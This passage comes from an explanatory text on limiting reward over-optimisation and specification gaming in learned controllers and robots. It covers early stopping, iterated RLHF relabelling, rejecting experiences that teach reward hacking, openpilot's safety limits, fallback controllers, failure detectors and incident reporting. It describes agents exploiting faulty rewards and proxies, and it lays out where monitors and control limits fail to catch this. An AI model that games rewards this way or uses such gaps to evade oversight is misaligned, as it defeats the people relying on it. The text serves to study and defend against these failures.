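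Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward are each a direction in that space. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight towards higher proxy reward at first raises the true reward too. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

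Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. The rule is to stop once

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible gain}.$$

If the true reward may differ from the proxy by an angle of up to 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy reward rises at less than half its steepest possible rate. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within that angle would be falling.

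Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule on thousands of combinations of small artificial environments and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to allow for the worst possible true reward, and the actual one is usually less adverse.

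The guarantee also depends on a correct upper limit on $\theta$. If developers think the proxy is better than it is, the rule may offer no protection. In practice, developers often use a simpler rule and stop training once measured success levels off, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did.

### Fresh labels on the newest behaviour

People can also keep labelling behaviour as it changes, which was the remedy for the endless *Pong* rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw.

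Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured over-optimisation across four rounds of training. In each round they collected preferences between the newest language model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised again. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, the gains diminished after the third round.

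Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest labels. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's model, because the continued model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Amin and colleagues likewise restarted their robots' controllers from the original pre-trained model.

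New labels help only if the judge can see what is wrong. More judgements from the same camera angle would not have revealed that the simulated hand only seemed to grasp the object.

### Rejecting a suspicious lesson

The limits above restrain a whole policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead examine single experiences before the machine learns from them:

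1. The program starts with experience that contains no reward hacking, and learns to predict rewards and future returns from it.
2. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner. One trains with the new experience and the other without it.
3. The program scores both copies using its current return estimator, which stays frozen during the comparison.
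4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

In one test, a simulated agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty button gives a large reward that encourages it to push the box down. A copy of the agent that learns to press the button scores worse by the standards in place before that learning, so the program discards what the copy learned.

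The method performed about as well as training with the true reward in four small grid worlds and on three simulated robots with planted faults, such as a sensor that adds a bonus to the reward when a four-legged robot hits the ground hard. If the return estimator is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, an accepted experience can make the resulting policy worse by at most $2\varepsilon$.

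In the same grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues asked whether a penalty like Laidlaw and colleagues' could have worked at any strength. In one of the four worlds, no strength both blocked the exploit and allowed the best legitimate behaviour. In the other three, whether any strength did both depended on the training run and how they calculated the penalty.

The method's main weakness is that if the early data rewards a bad shortcut, the estimator already rates it highly and the program will accept more of the same. A related problem arose in a grid world where a bucket made every tomato plant look watered. The method worked there only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket couldn't fool. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after the initial training did just as well, so comparing two copies made a difference in only two. Training the simulated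 robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, and nobody has yet reported a test on hardware.

### Openpilot's safety code

None of these methods guarantees a good controller, so engineers also limit what the controller can do. Openpilot runs separate safety code on a small processor between the driving software and the car. This code checks each command and blocks any that break a fixed limit. It doesn't use the driving model's estimates of the road, so the limits still apply to a model that has learned to exploit its simulator.

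The limits vary by car. On Toyotas, the code blocks commands to accelerate faster than 2 m/s² or brake harder than 3.5 m/s². It also caps the steering force and makes it build up over about a second. Pressing the brake ends openpilot's control, and pressing the accelerator overrides its speed commands. On many other models, the code also reduces the permitted steering force when the driver turns the wheel the other way.

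Simple limits are easy to test. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the checks compare a number with a threshold, so engineers only need to test values near that threshold. They also use mutation testing, in which a program adds small errors to the safety code to check that the tests then fail. A new version takes 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes, which makes it practical to run after every change.

The code can't check whether a gentle manoeuvre makes sense. Moving 3.5 metres sideways into the wrong lane over five seconds needs a peak sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². A car going round a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 30 metres per second needs twice that, so any sideways acceleration limit that lets the car take the bend will also let it change lanes into oncoming traffic.

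The same goes for driving slowly through a red light or braking for a shadow. A car that loses 20 mph in three seconds is braking at about 3 m/s², so the Toyota limit would allow much of the unneeded braking that Tesla owners complained about.

Tighter limits would block more mistakes, but also more emergency manoeuvres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 129 metres to stop if it brakes at 3.5 m/s², but only 56 metres at 8 m/s². If the system is limited to 3.5 m/s², the driver has to do any harder braking. The limits protect only people who leave them in place, which is a concern when anyone can modify the software.

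### Handing over to a simpler controller

A limit can block a command without providing a better one. Some machines therefore carry a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a monitor that triggers the switch to it. The learned controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still bring it to a safe state.

For a warehouse robot, the simple controller might just brake. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ and braking $a$, the monitor has to switch before the distance to an obstacle falls to

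$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² after a 0.1-second delay needs 2.2 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch from the learned controller to braking at least that far from an obstacle. If it switches only after the learned controller makes an obvious mistake, the robot may be too close to stop in time.

The formula assumes that the robot has seen the obstacle and knows how well it can brake, which limits what this proves. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software misjudged the pedestrian's path, so even a perfect braking controller that relied on it would have used the wrong path. Volvo's emergency braking would have been a better safeguard because it had its own sensors.

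The simple controller also needs a safe state to put the machine in. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a legged robot that stops moving its legs may fall over, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to ask the driver to take over first. If the driver doesn't respond, the car generally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop.

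### Detecting failure as it happens

A runtime failure detector checks for signs that a learned controller is failing or likely to fail, such as unfamiliar camera images, erratic plans or a lack of progress. If it finds any, it can stop the machine or call a person.

A failure detector's usefulness depends heavily on its alarm threshold. In one method that needs only successful attempts, engineers record the highest warning score in each of 99 successes and set the threshold at the fifth-highest. A new success under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. The 5% limit doesn't measure how many failures the detector will catch, and it no longer holds if the lighting or the products change.

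Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. Suppose robots make 1,000 attempts a day, of which 20 fail, and the detector catches 18 of the failures. It will also raise about 49 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be wrong. Operators may start to ignore them, or managers may raise the threshold to reduce complaints, which is the mistake illustrated by the braking examples.

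Such detectors struggle to catch specification gaming because a machine that exploits a proxy often looks competent. An arm may open the wrong drawer smoothly and without hesitation in a familiar scene. A detector built on Robometer's scores would have been little use, since those scores barely distinguished the wrong drawer from the right one. A sensor on each drawer would show which one the arm opened, but someone would have to anticipate the failure to know that the sensors were needed.

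### Rolling back and reporting

When a fault reaches a machine, the quickest remedy may be to return to the previous version, which is easiest if that version is still on the machine. *Physical AI* distinguishes releasing a controller from activating it on a robot. Keeping these steps separate lets a company switch versions without building a new one.

Rollback helps only if the earlier version was better, and Waymo's cars had also passed school buses before the August 2025 release. Rollback also leaves the fleet data unchanged. If a faulty controller's attempts entered the training set labelled as successes, the next version may learn the same fault unless engineers remove or relabel those attempts.

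A company should decide beforehand what will make it suspend a function. Suppose a fleet normally has two minor incidents a week, and the rule is to suspend after six in one week. Chance alone would trigger the rule about once in 60 weeks. If an update tripled the true rate, the rule would have about a 55% chance of being triggered in any given week. That chance may be acceptable for scratched parcels. For a car driving past a stopped school bus, one confirmed case may be enough to suspend the function near buses until somebody understands the cause.

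Companies make these decisions under some government oversight. In the United States, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. A separate NHTSA order, in the version that took effect in June 2025, requires companies to report a crash within five days if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

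That order concerns crashes, so a car that passes a loading school bus and hits nobody doesn't trigger a report. UN Regulation No. 157 is broader. It requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and tell the approval authority about critical incidents, including potential safety gaps as well as collisions, though they can only report the gaps they notice.
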